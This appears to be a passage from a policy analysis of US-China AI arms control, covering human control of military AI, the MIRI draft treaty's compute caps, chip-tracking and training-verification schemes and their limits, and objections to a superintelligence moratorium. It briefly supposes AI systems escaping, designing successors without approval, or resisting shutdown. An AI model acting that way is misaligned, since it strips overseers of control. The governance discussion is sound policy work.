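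Compliance would be hard to check in any case. A satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't show whether a person or a program ordered the launch. Human approval may also mean little. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says the Chinese army wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies, and an officer who stops to think slows it down. The US wants speed as well. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

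Pacing is the first step that directly affects the capability lead. Suppose an agreement halves the speed of progress at the frontier, while companies behind the frontier continue at full speed until they reach it. A lead of seven months' progress at the old pace would disappear in 14 months. The US would probably accept a limit only if it also slowed China, but China would then have to accept being behind for longer.

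### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

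The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who would eventually accept superintelligence and people who never would, and the figure doesn't show how many would still want a ban if China refused to join. The poll is good evidence that Americans are wary of superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular treaty.

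The statement has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Consensus could take a long time to reach, because the large survey Roussel and colleagues cite found AI researchers divided over the danger. Banning a system based on its future capabilities is also hard, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it.

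The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, deals with this by limiting the computation used to train a model. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility.

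These limits would ban a training run even one-tenth the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train that model, which came out in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but the draft also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient, since better algorithms would let developers do more within the same limit. Members could go as far as disabling a violator's facilities in response to a serious violation. MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

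A few politicians want something similar. VOA reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November about the danger of losing control of AI. Trump opposes any rules that would stifle the technology.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on human control of AI. Xi says he supports human control, and Bessent says Trump supports it for military decisions, so many governments might sign a pact that only stated the principle. To have much effect, a pact would need a trigger that inspectors could recognise, such as an AI system designing its successor without a person's approval, or a company being unable to shut a system down. Britain couldn't enforce the pact against the US or China, but it could offer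 the expertise of AISI, which has tested leading models from both countries.

### What inspectors can count

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. China also makes some advanced chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

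A chip could help prove its location by answering coded messages from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but not closer.

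Large data centres are also hard to hide. Including cooling and other equipment, an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 need around 140 megawatts and give off a lot of heat. But 1,000 need only 1.4 megawatts, which could easily pass for a factory's power use, and 16 use about as much as one 22-kilowatt car charger.

Whether a small secret site matters depends on what its owner wants to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might run at 40 percent of that rate during training. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is why the draft can leave such small groups of chips alone. A thousand chips would reach it in 29 days. If a country owned a million chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of them to rule out a hidden group of a thousand.

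But a small site could break the limit and still be far from the frontier. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about 40 years. So even if inspectors missed a small site, they could still prevent anyone from secretly repeating the largest training runs of 2025, at least for a few years.

They would also have to find out whether anyone is using the registered chips to train a banned model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would also keep copies of the model and a record of the training data. An inspector could then choose short stretches of the training at random, repeat them and check that the results matched. If the developer had falsified one stretch in 20, an inspector who checked 50 would have a 92 percent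 chance of finding at least one false record.

The inspector could do this inside a secure facility, so that the developer's secrets stayed there. But the method works only if the chips record their work accurately, and an owner with physical access may be able to tamper with them. Governments would also need to test the system before relying on it in a treaty between rivals.

Another option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a very large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a few chips can answer a customer's question, so slow connections would hinder large training runs more than ordinary use. They would be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting many tasks, because much of that work resembles answering customers' questions. A treaty that covered only pretraining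 would miss the improvement that comes from reinforcement learning, as would a limit based on perplexity.

### What inspectors can't count

Nobody can count algorithmic ideas, because a researcher can find a more efficient training method with a few chips and carry it across a border in her head. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after five years 1,000 H100s could do the equivalent of that 40-year training run in about two months.

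A country still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a nuclear bomb, so inspectors can look for much the same amounts every year. For AI, they would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power until it covered computers that universities and ordinary businesses own.

MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to stop this. Governments could close the large industrial laboratories and rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to learn of secret work. A ban would probably slow progress, since much of today's research happens in companies that employ thousands of people and need large experiments. But it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and it would be much harder to check than a limit on chips.

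Trained models are also hard to trace. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who stole a frontier model before a moratorium would avoid the most expensive part of the work, and no government can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Running many copies of a model or improving it still takes chips, so tracking chips would help even after a theft.

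A treaty based on computing power could work quite well at first but gradually become less reliable. It would be easiest to verify now, while frontier training depends on enormous data centres, but governments probably won't want it until they are more frightened.

### Objections to a moratorium

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Critics fear that China or the US would likewise sign a ban on superintelligence and secretly break it. But the biological weapons treaty had no inspections, so the case also supports a treaty with strict ones. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country can accept some doubt about whether its rival is complying if it considers a race dangerous enough. But a government that fears domination more than loss of control would want near-certainty, which current verification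 methods can't provide.

Another worry is that a moratorium would lock in today's ranking. If both countries had to stop now, American companies would still have better models and far more chips. The Soviet Union similarly suspected that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve an American lead. Trump has the opposite suspicion, saying in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

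Each fear makes sense for a different kind of agreement. A limit on frontier models helps the follower, which can keep improving until it reaches the limit, while a freeze on chips helps whoever has the most. Negotiators could combine the two, for instance by capping frontier training while letting China buy more chips for monitored use in hospitals and factories. China would get chips in return for accepting the cap, and the US would keep its lead in models for a while. But the US would have to relax chip controls that it has just tightened, and the extra chips would strengthen China if the agreement collapsed.

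A moratorium would also delay any good superintelligence might do. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent, and that a few years of safety research could halve it, should accept a delay of that length. The same reasoning is an argument against a permanent ban, because waiting would stop being worthwhile once further research no longer made superintelligence much safer.

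MIRI's draft would reduce the benefits lost to a moratorium by letting people keep using existing models, which most businesses have barely begun to adopt. Specialised systems for finding drugs or designing materials could bring further benefits, provided their developers stayed within the limits on training.

An authority that could inspect every large data centre and order some to close would have a great deal of power. It could abuse its access to steal trade secrets, or favour the countries that control it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has already rejected any "globalist scheme of control" and said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Governments could give the authority a narrow mandate, choose inspectors from rival countries and require members to renew its powers every few years. People who worry about tyranny have reasons to fear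 such an authority, but also to fear superintelligence controlled by one government, which would concentrate power far more.

These safeguards don't solve the problem of enforcing the treaty against a nuclear power. If China or the US broke it, the authority could publish the evidence and other members could impose sanctions, but bombing the violator's data centres would risk nuclear war. Each superpower's main protection would be its ability to resume its own programme if the other cheated. This works only if inspectors detect the cheating before it produces a large lead.

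### Cooperating without ending the competition

Bessent insists that the Shenzhen understanding does not affect the AI race. According to Frudd, when CNBC asked how the US could work with China and still win, Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead," but he thought an agreement to keep people involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

Cold War history supports his view of the lower steps. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, while each continued to build nuclear weapons. Neither measure required much trust. A country can similarly report an escaped AI agent, exchange tests for dangerous behaviour and keep people in charge of missiles without giving up its lead.

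Pacing is different because it limits how far ahead anyone can get. The two countries could still compete over who uses AI best, sells the most chips or builds the most useful robots. China's AI Plus plan already focuses on putting AI to use, and American officials want most of the world to run on American technology. Each country could still pursue its aim under a limit on frontier training, or even a ban on superintelligence.

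The aim of decisive superiority is hard to reconcile with slowing AI development. Frudd reports that at a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", then added that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this can accept a hotline, but he has little reason to accept a limit on the pace of development unless he fears losing control of AI more than he fears coming second.
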